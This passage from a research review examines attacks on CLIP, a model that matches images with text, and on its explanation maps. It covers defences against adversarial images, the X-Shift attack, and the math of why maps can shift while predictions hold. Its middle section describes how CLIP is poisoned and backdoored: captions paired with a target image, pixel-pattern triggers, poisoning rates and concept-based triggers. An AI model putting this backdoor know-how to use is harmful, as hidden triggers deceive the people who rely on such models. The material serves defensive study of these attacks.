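On 15 collections not used in training, SAFT classified 35.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. The size of this improvement is uncertain because Yu and colleagues reported results for TGA-ZSR that average 40.6% on the same collections, with the same encoder and budget. SAFT also uses the loss from TGA-ZSR by default, so it too trains on maps, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate it by classification and retrieval. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) likewise evaluates its defence by accuracy under AutoAttack, reporting 43.9% for its best version, 37.6% for TeCoA and 37.2% for FARE.

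An attacker can also alter the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAF, which fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder on attacked texts. The paper reports classification accuracy, retrieval, the quality of generated images and how well text can be reconstructed from its embedding. Patch-text similarity maps also depend on the text embedding, so a small change in wording could presumably change a map even if the image stays the same.

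### Poisoning and backdoors

CLIP learns from captioned images that companies collect from the internet, where an attacker can also publish images. Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to poison models of this kind, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. To make CLIP classify a particular photograph as a basketball, the attacker adds copies of it to the training data, each with a different caption that mentions basketball. Training then pulls the photograph's embedding towards those captions' embeddings.

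With ordinary labelled data, an attacker can attach the wrong label to an image, and the model has to learn that label. CLIP learns from image-caption pairs, so training could instead move the caption's embedding towards the photograph's and leave the image encoder almost unchanged. Pairing the photograph with many different captions makes the attack more likely to work, because moving one image embedding is easier than moving many caption embeddings.

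Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on the 3 million captioned images in Conceptual Captions. With three poisoned examples, or 0.0001% of the set, about 40% of the models assigned the target photograph to the attacker's choice of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. With 15 poisoned examples in a set of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. At the same poisoning rate, an attacker would need 400 examples among the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used, but these experiments don't show how often the attack would succeed at that scale.

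A backdoor requires more poisoned images because it has to work on any image. The attacker puts a small pattern, such as a checkerboard of 16×16 pixels, on many training images and gives them all captions for the target category. When 300 of the 3 million training images (0.01%) were poisoned this way, the model assigned test images with the pattern to the attacker's category about half the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean images, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

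Carlini and Terzis also measured the effect on embeddings. Two unrelated images typically had a similarity of 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both carried the pattern. This measure is useful because it does not depend on the categories someone later chooses for classification.

CleanCLIP removes backdoors from a model that someone has already trained. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, reason that the backdoor consists of a false association between an image pattern and a text, so the model should relearn images and texts partly on their own. They fine-tune it on clean pairs with the loss

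$$\lambda_1L_{CLIP}+\lambda_2L_{SS}$$

L_CLIP is CLIP's usual loss, which matches images with captions. L_SS matches each image with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy, and pushes each away from the others of its kind in the batch. Neither the image comparison nor the caption comparison rewards an association between the trigger and the target category. The fine-tuning used 100,000 pairs, about 3.3% of the number used in the original training.

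Bansal and colleagues trained a model with 1,500 poisoned images. Before they applied the CleanCLIP defence, the model labelled about 99% of test images with the trigger as "banana", the attacker's category. The average similarity between the embeddings of a clean image and the same image with the trigger works out at 0.19, compared with 0.80 in an unpoisoned model. CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the poisoned model relied only on the trigger. They inferred this from embeddings and labels, although explanation maps exist to test this kind of claim about an image's regions.

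A defender can also look for the poisoned examples before training the final model. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned images have unusually sparse surroundings in embedding space. One of the detection scores they adopt compares each image with its k nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

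Here d_k(q) is the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over q's neighbours o. If that distance is 0.6 for an image and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, which marks the image as an outlier. A score near 1 is normal. With such detectors, a defender can check 3 million pairs within 15 minutes on four GPUs. The search also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data. A popular public CLIP model had learned this backdoor.

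*C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses things that already appear in photographs as triggers, rather than patterns added to the pixels. In the paper's example, the trigger is water and the target category is "boat". The attacker scores every training image for how strongly it shows water and relabels the top 1% as boats, without changing any pixels. The poisoned model then classifies a duck on a pond as a boat. The attacker needs full control of the fine-tuning, a stronger assumption than being able to publish images online.

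On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the attack succeeded every time with each of ten trigger concepts. One concept, "airplane", was also the target category, so its success rate probably includes correct classifications. On a harder dataset with more categories, the attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences that had nearly eliminated several older backdoors.

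Hu and colleagues came closer to studying explanations than most. Before designing their attack, they used an interpretability tool to list the concepts that individual attention heads in CLIP respond to, and they found that an older backdoor changed those lists in the later layers. But they measured success in the usual way, by the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label and the accuracy on clean images. An explanation map for this attack would be useful. If it highlighted the water around a duck misclassified as "boat", it would be faithful, but a viewer might accept water as a sensible reason for that label.

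### How far the neglect extends

The table lists the measures that these studies use to decide whether an attack or defence worked.

| Study | Attack or defence | Measure of success | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | FARE | Accuracy, captions, answers | None |
| Yu and colleagues | TGA-ZSR | Accuracy | Maps in the training loss and in examples |
| Huang and colleagues | X-Transfer | Loss of accuracy, retrieval, captions, answers | None |
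| Zhang and colleagues | SAFT | Accuracy, retrieval | Maps in the training loss |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | LEAF | Accuracy, retrieval, generated images, recovered text | None |
| Carlini and Terzis | Poisoning and backdoors | Attacker's label, similarity of embeddings | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | CleanCLIP | Attacker's label, clean accuracy, distance between embeddings | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Detection of poisoned data | Correct sorting of training pairs | None |
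| Hu and colleagues | Concept backdoor | Attacker's label, clean accuracy | Concepts of attention heads |

Researchers have studied how attacks on CLIP affect captioning, question answering and image generation. Huang and colleagues describe their perturbation as transferring across data, domains, models and tasks, but the tasks do not include producing an explanation.

Attacks on explanations were already a research field, so the neglect is specific to CLIP. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 papers, though some of these cover defences or attacks on fairness measures. Their classification includes attacks on explanations that use adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors, which are all the types of attack that researchers had made on CLIP's predictions. They credit Ghorbani and colleagues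 (2019) with the first attack on an explanation method. That attack predates CLIP and, like X-Shift, preserves the model's prediction.

The strongest evidence that researchers did not entirely neglect explanations comes from Yu and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that small perturbations shift CLIP's patch-text similarity maps. They computed each map for the correct category both before and after the attack, so a change of text did not cause the shift. However, they designed their attacks to change the prediction, and the examples they show are misclassified images. Those examples do not show whether an attacker can shift the map while keeping the prediction correct. Babadi and Karimipour took up that question with X-Shift in 2026, five years after the first poisoning attack on CLIP.

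### Possible reasons

Researchers seldom explain why they leave something out of a paper, so most of the possible reasons are inferences from what they measured and when. Their own statements give some support to two reasons, habit and practicality, but those statements are about why they chose their targets and do not mention explanation maps.

There is good evidence that habit helped keep accuracy the standard measure. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that they could attack the text encoder as well, but they concentrated on images because most earlier work had done so. Yu and colleagues followed the testing protocol of TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and Zhang and colleagues then followed Yu and colleagues' protocol. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) also repeats TeCoA's training set-up and reports results under the same standard attacks. A shared protocol makes new results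 easy to compare with old ones, whereas researchers who measure explanation maps have no earlier figures to compare against. But researchers do add measures when they think something is missing, as LEAF did for attacked texts. Habit also doesn't explain why accuracy became the standard.

Accuracy probably became the standard because it is easy to measure. Test sets come with correct labels, so anyone can recompute the percentage. Explanation maps have no agreed correct version, so researchers evaluate them with proxies, which can disagree. Baniecki and Biecek also cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that judging explanations by eye can favour methods that merely look compelling.

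The lack of ground truth makes it hard to evaluate explanation integrity, but it doesn't prevent researchers from measuring how far a map moves. Anyone running an accuracy test on attacked images could also compute the top-k overlap between the maps before and after the attack, with little extra computation. This would not have shown that the new map was false, but it would have shown how often the map changed enough to raise that question. The lack of ground truth therefore doesn't explain why so few studies reported even the movement.

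Attacks on explanations may also have seemed impractical to security researchers, who take realism seriously. Carlini and Terzis rejected poisoning rates that would have required altering a million images in CLIP's training data, and Huang and colleagues argue in *X-Transfer Attacks* that attacks without access to the model are more realistic. An attacker who wants to change an explanation map usually has to know which explanation method the victim uses. Baniecki and Biecek describe an example in which an attack on one method left the average of three others largely intact.

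Yet researchers in the same field accept unrealistic assumptions when they test the robustness of predictions. The evaluations of TeCoA, TGA-ZSR and SAFT all give the attacker the model's weights, because a defence should withstand the worst case. This assumption is more realistic for CLIP than for most models, since anyone can download the weights and the common explanation methods are public. Baniecki and Biecek also note that later attacks on explanations do not need access to the model. Researchers who doubt that such attacks are practical have more reason to test how well the attacks transfer between explanation methods than to leave them untested.

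Timing accounts for part of the delay. Carlini and Terzis published their attack in 2021, the year CLIP appeared. The study that reported CLIP's reversed maps followed in 2022, CLIP Surgery in 2023 and Grad-ECLIP in 2025. The first attackers therefore had few explanation methods designed for CLIP to target, although they did have general ones such as RISE, available since 2018, and the method Chefer and colleagues published in 2021. Timing does not explain why the studies of 2025 and 2026 also left explanations out, when several methods were available.

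Some researchers may have assumed that making predictions robust would make the maps robust too. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack works fundamentally because the network is vulnerable. If so, repairing the network should also repair its explanations, which would then need no separate defence. Yu and colleagues connect the two in the opposite direction. They say a displaced map often leads to a changed prediction, and they stabilize the map in order to stabilize the prediction.

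Either connection may hold to some extent, and experiments are needed to show how robust fine-tuning affects the maps. But a defence that protects predictions does not automatically protect the maps. FARE, for example, does not directly constrain the patch outputs. It is also hard to document that researchers assumed robust predictions would bring robust maps, because those who never measured the maps did not have to say what they expected of them.

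Finally, the poor reputation of CLIP's maps would explain some caution between 2022 and 2023, because a security researcher could reasonably have decided that the maps needed fixing before anyone attacked them. It explains the later work poorly. Li and colleagues found that patch-text similarity maps from the original ViT-B/32 favour the background on average. A year later, Yu and colleagues described that encoder's maps of clean images as highly accurate and used its maps as the target for training. At least in this case, distrust of the maps does not explain why the researchers judged the trained model by its labels.

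## Why a map can change while the prediction stays the same

CLIP reduces an image to an embedding of a few hundred numbers before it computes any score. Many changes to the pixels cancel out in this process and leave the embedding unchanged, but they can still change an explanation map, which depends on other quantities in the network. Patch-text similarity maps are especially loosely connected to the score because they come from outputs that the score doesn't use. Maps made from gradients can also change because two nearby images can have the same score but very different gradients.

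### More pixels than embedding numbers

ViT-B/16 turns the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image into an embedding φ(x) of 512 numbers. For a very small perturbation δ, the new embedding is approximately

$$\varphi(x+\delta)\approx\varphi(x)+J\delta$$

J is the Jacobian, a table with 512 rows and 150,528 columns. Each row is the gradient of one embedding entry with respect to the pixels.

To first order, the embedding stays the same if Jδ = 0. This is a system of 512 linear equations with 150,528 unknowns. Each equation rules out at most one independent direction, so the number of directions left is

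$$150{,}528-\mathrm{rank}(J)\ \ge\ 150{,}528-512=150{,}016$$

Every score depends on the image only through φ(x), so a perturbation along these directions preserves the score for every text, including texts the attacker has never seen. An attacker who needs to preserve only one score has a single equation to satisfy. If only the predicted category must stay the same, all the scores can change as long as that category's score stays highest. X-Shift uses some of this freedom to move the image embedding. Babadi and Karimipour report average cosine similarities of 0.805 to 0.977 between the clean and attacked embeddings.

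Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) make the same counting argument in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, with CLIP as their main example. For one image, they also measured how fast the embedding changed along different directions, and the results agreed with the Jacobian. But the remaining directions, at most 512 of them, can have a large effect. Salman and colleagues could make an image's embedding match that of a completely different image with changes too small to notice.

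The count does not yet show that the map changes. Let h_p(x) be the heat at patch p, and g_p its gradient with respect to the pixels, so that a small perturbation changes the heat by about g_p·δ. One can split g_p into two parts:

$$g_p=J^{\top}\lambda+r_p,\qquad Jr_p=0$$

The gradient of patch p's heat is g_p = Jᵀλ + r_p, where the rows of J are the embedding's gradients and r_p is perpendicular to all of them. If r_p is zero, any perturbation δ that preserves the embedding to first order also preserves the heat to first order, because g_p·δ = λ·(Jδ) = 0. If r_p is not zero, an attacker can take a small step along it, which leaves the embedding unchanged to first order but raises the heat at a rate of ‖r_p‖². The map is therefore fixed only if the gradient of every patch's heat lies in the span of the embedding's gradients.

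Suppose a toy image has two pixel values, a and b, and its embedding is the single number a + b. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the embedding unchanged. The map's heat also stays the same if it is defined as 3(a + b), but it rises by 1 if it is defined as the value of a.

Any map computed from the embedding alone meets the condition for being fixed. But explanation maps for CLIP take their spatial detail from the patches, and their gradients need not lie in the span. If g_p pointed in a random direction, on average 0.3% of its squared length (512/150,528) would lie in the span. The real overlap is probably larger, since the map and the embedding share most of the network.

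Some of the free directions are useless to the attacker because they also leave the map unchanged. A vision transformer's first layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and any change this layer discards has no effect on later layers. In ViT-B/32, a patch has 3,072 values and the vector has 768, so the layer discards at least 2,304 directions per patch, or 112,896 across the 49 patches. That leaves roughly 37,000 directions for the attacker. In ViT-B/16, both numbers are 768, and the layer discards almost nothing. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found only two such directions per patch in a pretrained ViT of that size.

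The number of directions also says little about how far the heat can move. Within a budget ε, the largest first-order change in a patch's heat that preserves the embedding is

$$\max_{J\delta=0,\ \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} g_p\cdot\delta\;=\;\varepsilon\,\min_{\lambda}\sum_i\big|(g_p-J^{\top}\lambda)_i\big|$$

Without the condition on the embedding, the attacker would move every pixel value by ε in the helpful direction and gain ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g_p. The condition removes the part of that gain that the embedding's own gradients can account for. The remaining gain could be very small even in a model with 150,016 free directions, so only a measurement can show whether the map changes enough to mislead anyone.

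A first-order argument is exact only for infinitesimal steps. With a budget of 4/255, products of pixel changes may matter, and a straight step along a free direction gradually changes the embedding. An attacker can correct for this by recomputing J after every small step. If the rows of J are independent and the network is smooth, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the images near x with exactly the same embedding form a 150,016-dimensional surface, which the attacker can follow. The theorem does not give the extent of this surface, and rounding to whole pixel values moves the image slightly off it. The "honest report" objection also remains, because this argument does not show whether the new map is false.

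### Final patch outputs and the class token

Patch-text similarity maps give the attacker extra room because of the way a vision transformer ends. In the last attention step, the class token and every patch take separate weighted averages of the same value vectors, as *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) describes:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and i = 0 is the class token. The feed-forward step then transforms each token separately, and the network ends. No later step lets the class token take in the patches' final outputs z_i, so the derivative of CLIP's training loss with respect to them is zero:

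$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=0\quad\text{for every patch } i$$

*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) makes the same observation and attributes the weak match between patches and text to it. Training shapes the patch outputs indirectly, because the patches and the class token share the same weights, but it never penalises a patch output for resembling the wrong text.

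Someone with access to the network's internals could replace every final patch output with random numbers. This would turn the patch-text similarity map into noise but leave every score exactly the same. An attacker who can alter only pixels has less freedom. Any pixel change passes through 11 earlier layers, whose patch outputs influence the class token, and then through the last layer's keys and values. Only after that point can changes to the patches alter the map without affecting the score.

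Changes to different patches can cancel out in the class token's average. Suppose the class token gives patches A and B a weight of 0.01 each, and a perturbation adds a vector u to A's value and subtracts it from B's without affecting the weights. The class token's average does not change, since 0.01u − 0.01u = 0. But if patch A gives itself a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.05, its own average shifts by 0.2u − 0.05u = 0.15u, and its similarity to the text can change.

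Patches that receive almost no attention from the class token are even easier to exploit, because their values hardly affect the score. CLIP probably has many of these, since Zhao and colleagues found its attention concentrated on a few patches. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports the same pattern and calls these few patches "global". The global patches also receive attention from the other patches, however, so their values help to determine both the score and the map.

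Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, measured how much is different between the patches' final outputs and what the patches pass to the class token. They calculated each patch's contribution to the class token's attention output in a given layer:

$$C_i=W_{proj}\sum_h A^{h}_{0i}\,W^{h}_{OV}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

LN(x_i) is the patch's normalised input to the layer, and A is the class token's attention weight on that patch in head h. The matrix W_OV turns the input into what that head would add to the class token, and W_proj projects the result into the embedding space, where it can be compared with a text.

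Liu and colleagues checked whether the patch most similar to an object's name lay inside the box around that object, using photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. With ViT-B/16, it did 65.7% of the time for last-layer contributions, but only 19.9% of the time for final patch outputs. With the larger ViT-L/14, the figures were 68.9% and 14.0%.

They also looked for the step that causes the gap. In ViT-B/16, the patches' own attention outputs had an accuracy of 48.9%, which fell to 19.2% once the network added them to the patches' earlier states. Replacing the feed-forward output with its average over all patches made little further difference. This complicates Li and colleagues' view that the feed-forward steps are partly responsible for CLIP's reversed maps. Both studies compare maps with the object locations people marked, so they do not show which map is more faithful.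 Still, they give good reason to think that the final patch outputs carry different information from what reaches the class token.

Researchers have disagreed about how much local information CLIP learns. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) argues that the model must connect parts of an image with parts of a caption, because it could not otherwise match a detailed description of a baseball scene to the right photograph. *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (2022) classified individual patches by comparing them with category names, found low accuracy, and concluded that CLIP's training does not ensure that patches match the corresponding text. The results from TraceCLIP suggest that both are partly right, because the local information exists but is hard to recover from the final patch outputs.

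A map of the contributions C_i would be more closely related to the score, but an attacker could still change it. Preserving the class token's attention output fixes the sum of the contributions, including the class token's own, but not the individual terms. The attacker can therefore lower the heat on one patch and raise it on another by the same amount.

### Curvature

For maps made from gradients, the attacker's room depends on how quickly the gradient changes between images with the same score. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain this geometrically. Let g(x) be the model's score for the predicted category, and let the map be the gradient scaled to length 1:

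$$h(x)=\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}$$

All images with the same score as x form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. An attacker who wants to preserve the score moves along the surface. If the surface is curved, the gradient changes direction as the attacker moves, so the map can change while the score stays the same. For a linear model, the surface is flat, so the gradient has the same direction everywhere and the map cannot change.

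Curvature measures how much the gradient's direction turns per unit of distance along a surface of constant output. A circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that moves all 150,528 of them by 4/255 covers a straight-line distance of about 6.1. Moving 6.1 units along the circle turns the gradient, which is perpendicular to it, by 0.61 radians, or 35 degrees. A change that is hardly visible in any single pixel can therefore be long enough to turn the gradient considerably, even on a gently curved surface.

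Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks with smooth activation functions, provided that the gradient does not become too small and the surface near the image is connected. For two images p and p₀ on the same surface,

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here λ_max is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the shortest distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. On a strongly curved surface, d can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so the map can change even more.

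The number β describes the sharpness of the activation function. Many image classifiers use ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its corner at zero gives the network's equal-score surfaces sharp edges, where the perpendicular direction jumps. The softplus function rounds the corner off:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

A large β gives almost the same function as ReLU, and a small β gives a gentler bend.

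This suggests a defence called β-smoothing, which computes the map on a copy of the network where softplus replaces ReLU, with β around 1. The original network still makes the prediction. Lowering β on manipulated images restored maps close to the originals. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps, with 100 attempts for each explanation method. These attacks could still change the maps, but the results resembled the target less than without smoothing. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, protected about as well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 runs of the network, whereas β-smoothing needs one.

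The drawback of β-smoothing is that the map describes a different network from the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps come to resemble those of other explanation methods as β falls, so smoothing changes the maps of clean images too. The defence makes maps more stable, but the bound does not show whether the smoothed maps are faithful. A large bound also does not prove that an attack will succeed, because it limits only the worst case.

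Even a perfectly accurate model can have misleading gradients in directions along which real photographs never vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem showing that one can extend a function from a surface of realistic data to all possible inputs and freely choose its derivatives perpendicular to that surface. Someone who controls the model could therefore shape its gradient maps while preserving its predictions on realistic images. The curvature argument concerns a weaker attacker, who can alter only the image.

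### The first experiments on image classifiers

The founding experiments date from 2017 to 2019, before CLIP existed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then made a second network for inputs with a constant vector m added to every image. They cancelled the shift by adjusting the bias b of each neuron in the first layer:

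$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

Everything after that point is identical in the two networks. Both classified 98.3% of the test digits correctly, and their raw gradients were the same. But several explanation methods gave different maps for the two networks. One of these methods multiplies the gradient by the input, so a pixel with value 1 and gradient 2 gets a heat of 2. After a shift of −1, the pixel's value is 0 and so is its heat, although its effect on the prediction has not changed. Kindermans and colleagues were able to choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

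This result comes from the reference point, the input value that a method treats as zero importance, rather than from spare directions, unused patch outputs or curvature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise traces many failures of explanation methods to hidden choices of this kind. The experiment changed the network along with the images, so it is not an attack on a fixed model. If CLIP's first layer cancelled a shift in the input, patch outputs, attention weights and internal gradients would all stay the same, so most of CLIP's explanation methods would pass the test. RISE might fail because it covers parts of the image with zeros, which would represent a different shade after the shift.

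In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017; conference version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attacked a fixed model, SqueezeNet. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and searched for perturbations that changed the map as much as possible without changing the label. One version lowered the heat of the 1,000 most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the heat in a chosen region. In one example, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network still classified a truck correctly, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

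The attacks worked on simple gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient over a series of images between a reference and the input) and DeepLIFT (which passes importance back through the layers). Integrated gradients were the hardest to change. For all three methods, even after random changes of 8/255 to each pixel value, fewer than 30% of the original top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. But the random changes did not alter the overall shape of the maps much, so pixel overlap makes the maps seem more different than they would look to a person. The attacks reduced the overlap much further and also visibly moved the highlighted areas.

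Ghorbani and colleagues explain their results by the number of pixels and by curvature. When the image changes by δ, a gradient map changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the table of the score's second derivatives (the Hessian). In a linear model, H is zero. They then consider a simple curved model, a function q of one weighted sum of the pixels, in which the relative change in the importance of every pixel is

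$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}$$

If the attacker moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, that sum can still grow with the number of pixels, so small pixel changes can add up to a large change in w·δ. This explains how a map's overall strength can change but not how its heat can move, because the relative change is the same for every pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to a fixed total, which removes such a change. In this simple model, the attacker also moves the pixels in the same direction whether the target is the map or the prediction.

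In deeper networks, the map and the prediction can be sensitive to different changes in the image. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the map fastest was close to perpendicular to the direction that changed the score fastest. This is direct evidence that an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction, at least for gradient maps. Maps of CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, were also harder to change than maps of ImageNet photographs. This agrees with the argument about the number of pixels, although the experiments used different networks for the two datasets.

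Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. A gradient map shows how sensitive the model is to each pixel at one particular image, and it may do this correctly both before and after the attack. Their view anticipates the "honest report" objection. Since both maps may be correct, their experiment shows more clearly that the maps are unstable than that they are false.

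Dombrowski and colleagues had more control over the result. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and perturbed one until its map resembled the map of the other, h^t, by minimising

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

where g now stands for all of the network's outputs. The second term preserves the model's confidence in every category, a stricter requirement than keeping the label. With 1,000 ImageNet categories, it imposes at most 1,000 equations on 150,528 pixel values, which leaves at least 149,528 free directions.

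Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every image kept its label, and the vector of category probabilities typically changed by around 0.001. In one demonstration, the manipulated map displayed the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". The attack gave comparable results on three other networks. They did not limit the change to any single pixel but showed that the images stayed very similar overall, so their perturbations are hard to compare with those made under a per-pixel limit such as 4/255.

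This experiment shows that the map can be changed to almost anything while the prediction stays the same, and the success of smoothing is evidence that curvature is a cause. Smoothing also protected methods that pass importance back through the layers, but the evidence for curvature is less complete for them because the proof covers only gradients.

### Which causes apply to CLIP

The argument from the number of pixels applies directly to CLIP, since its images have as many values as those in the ImageNet experiments and its embedding has only 512 numbers. The separation between final patch outputs and the score could not have appeared in the early experiments, because their networks had no class token and the attacked maps were calculated from the score itself. This separation affects patch-text similarity maps but not the other common kinds.

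Curvature matters less for CLIP than the early experiments might suggest. Patch-text similarity maps contain no gradients, so the theorem does not apply to them. CLIP's feed-forward steps also use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so the network has no sharp corners. At zero, this function bends about as sharply as softplus with β = 3.4, though CLIP's attention and normalisation steps add further curvature.

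Grad-ECLIP uses a gradient, but an attacker can change its maps without relying on curvature. The gradient in its formula depends only on the class token's state after the last attention step. If the attacker preserves this state, the score and the gradient stay the same, but the values and weights of individual patches can still change as long as the changes cancel out in the sum. Curvature is more important for the method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention weights by gradients in every layer.

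With RISE, a perturbation that preserves the score of the whole image can still change the scores of the masked copies. Even 8,000 copies add only 8,000 equations, far fewer than the number of pixel values, so preserving the prediction does not determine this map either. The attack is difficult in practice because the masks are random, and a perturbation that works for one set of masks may have little effect on the average over another.

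## The X-Shift attack on CLIP's explanation maps

X-Shift is an attack on CLIP that changes the patch-text similarity map while preserving the model's prediction. Babadi and Karimipour introduced it in May 2026 in a workshop paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In one of their examples, CLIP still predicts "cat" while the highlighted area of the map moves from the cat to the background.

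Babadi and Karimipour claim that an attacker can manipulate the maps without changing the prediction. They also claim that the attack affects encoders and explanation methods it was not prepared for, and that ordinary attacks on predictions do not shift the maps in the same way, even with much larger budgets. Their figures support the first claim reasonably well, at least for the predicted category, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

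### What the attacker optimises

The attacker chooses a text that does not describe the main object, such as "ground" for a photograph of a cat. An optimisation procedure then searches for a perturbation, within a budget of 4/255, that changes the explanation map but preserves CLIP's prediction. The explanation term of the objective favours a closer match between patches and the attacker's text, which is meant to move the heat from the cat to patches that resemble ground. One prediction term is meant to keep the original prediction unchanged, and another, the margin term, is meant to keep the original category ahead of its competitors.

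The attacker chooses a concept, and the image's content determines where the explanation map should show heat. This resembles the semitargeted attacks in Noppel's classification, because each image gets its own target.

Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box, a term for attackers who know only part of a system. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, but the search needs gradients with respect to the pixels, which requires white-box access to the image encoder. "Grey-box" would better describe someone who prepares an image on one encoder and submits it to a product that uses another, relying on the attack to transfer.

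### How far the maps moved

Babadi and Karimipour tested three of CLIP's image encoders: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14, which cuts an image into 256 patches. The images came from ImageNet, Flickr30k (photographs with captions) and MS-COCO (photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects). They mainly measured the top-k overlap between the maps before and after the attack. A lower overlap means that the map changed more. In the main results, the overlap ranged from 0.450 to 0.867.

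These values make the maps seem to change more than they do. If m of the k top patches stay in the top k, the two sets contain 2k − m different patches in total, so the overlap J and the share of patches kept are

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m},\qquad \frac{m}{k}=\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

An overlap of 0.450 means that about 62% of the top k patches stayed in the top k, and 0.867 means that about 93% did. (Converting an average overlap this way slightly overstates the share that stayed.) Two unrelated maps would share about 20% of their top patches if k were a fifth of all patches. Even the largest average shift therefore left most of the highlighted area in place. A viewer could still be misled if the few highest-scoring patches were among those that dropped out, and the overlap would not show this because it weights every patch in the top k equally.

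Babadi and Karimipour also report the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 when all patches keep their order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. In their transfer experiment, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.84 when they tested an attacked image on the encoder used to create it. This also suggests that the attack only partly reorders the patches.

Two other measures barely change under the attack, probably because of how they are calculated. The soft overlap, which applies a softmax to each map and compares the resulting weights, stayed above 0.98. Babadi and Karimipour attribute this to the smoothness of CLIP's maps. Patch similarities often differ by only a few hundredths, and unless a small temperature magnifies these gaps, the softmax produces nearly equal weights. Almost any two maps would then have a soft overlap close to 1. The earth mover's distance measures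 how much work it takes to turn one set of values into another. The paper's formula seems to compare only the values and ignore their positions, so swapping a map's left and right halves would give a distance of zero from the original.

None of these measures shows where the heat went. The paper claims that X-Shift redirects the maps towards irrelevant regions, but a low overlap could equally result from heat spreading within the object, such as from a cat's face to its tail. The claim could be tested directly by using the object outlines in MS-COCO to measure how much of the heat lies inside the object before and after the attack.

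The meaning of the overlap also depends on which text the map is for. The paper's appendix defines the overlap on the map for "a target concept", which could mean either the cat or the attacker's text, "ground". Someone checking a "cat" prediction would look at the map for "cat" and have no reason to open the one for "ground", so an overlap measured on the "ground" map would not describe what they see. If the clean map is for "cat" and the attacked one is for "ground", the two would differ even without an attack.

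Moving the heat in a map does not necessarily make the map worse if it was already wrong. According to Babadi and Karimipour, the clean maps highlight the true object, whereas Li and colleagues found that raw CLIP's maps favour the background on average. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) also warn in *Needle in a Patched Haystack* that similarity-based maps are fragile and often misleading, but they studied language models that accept images, so this is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

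### Transfer to other encoders and explanation methods

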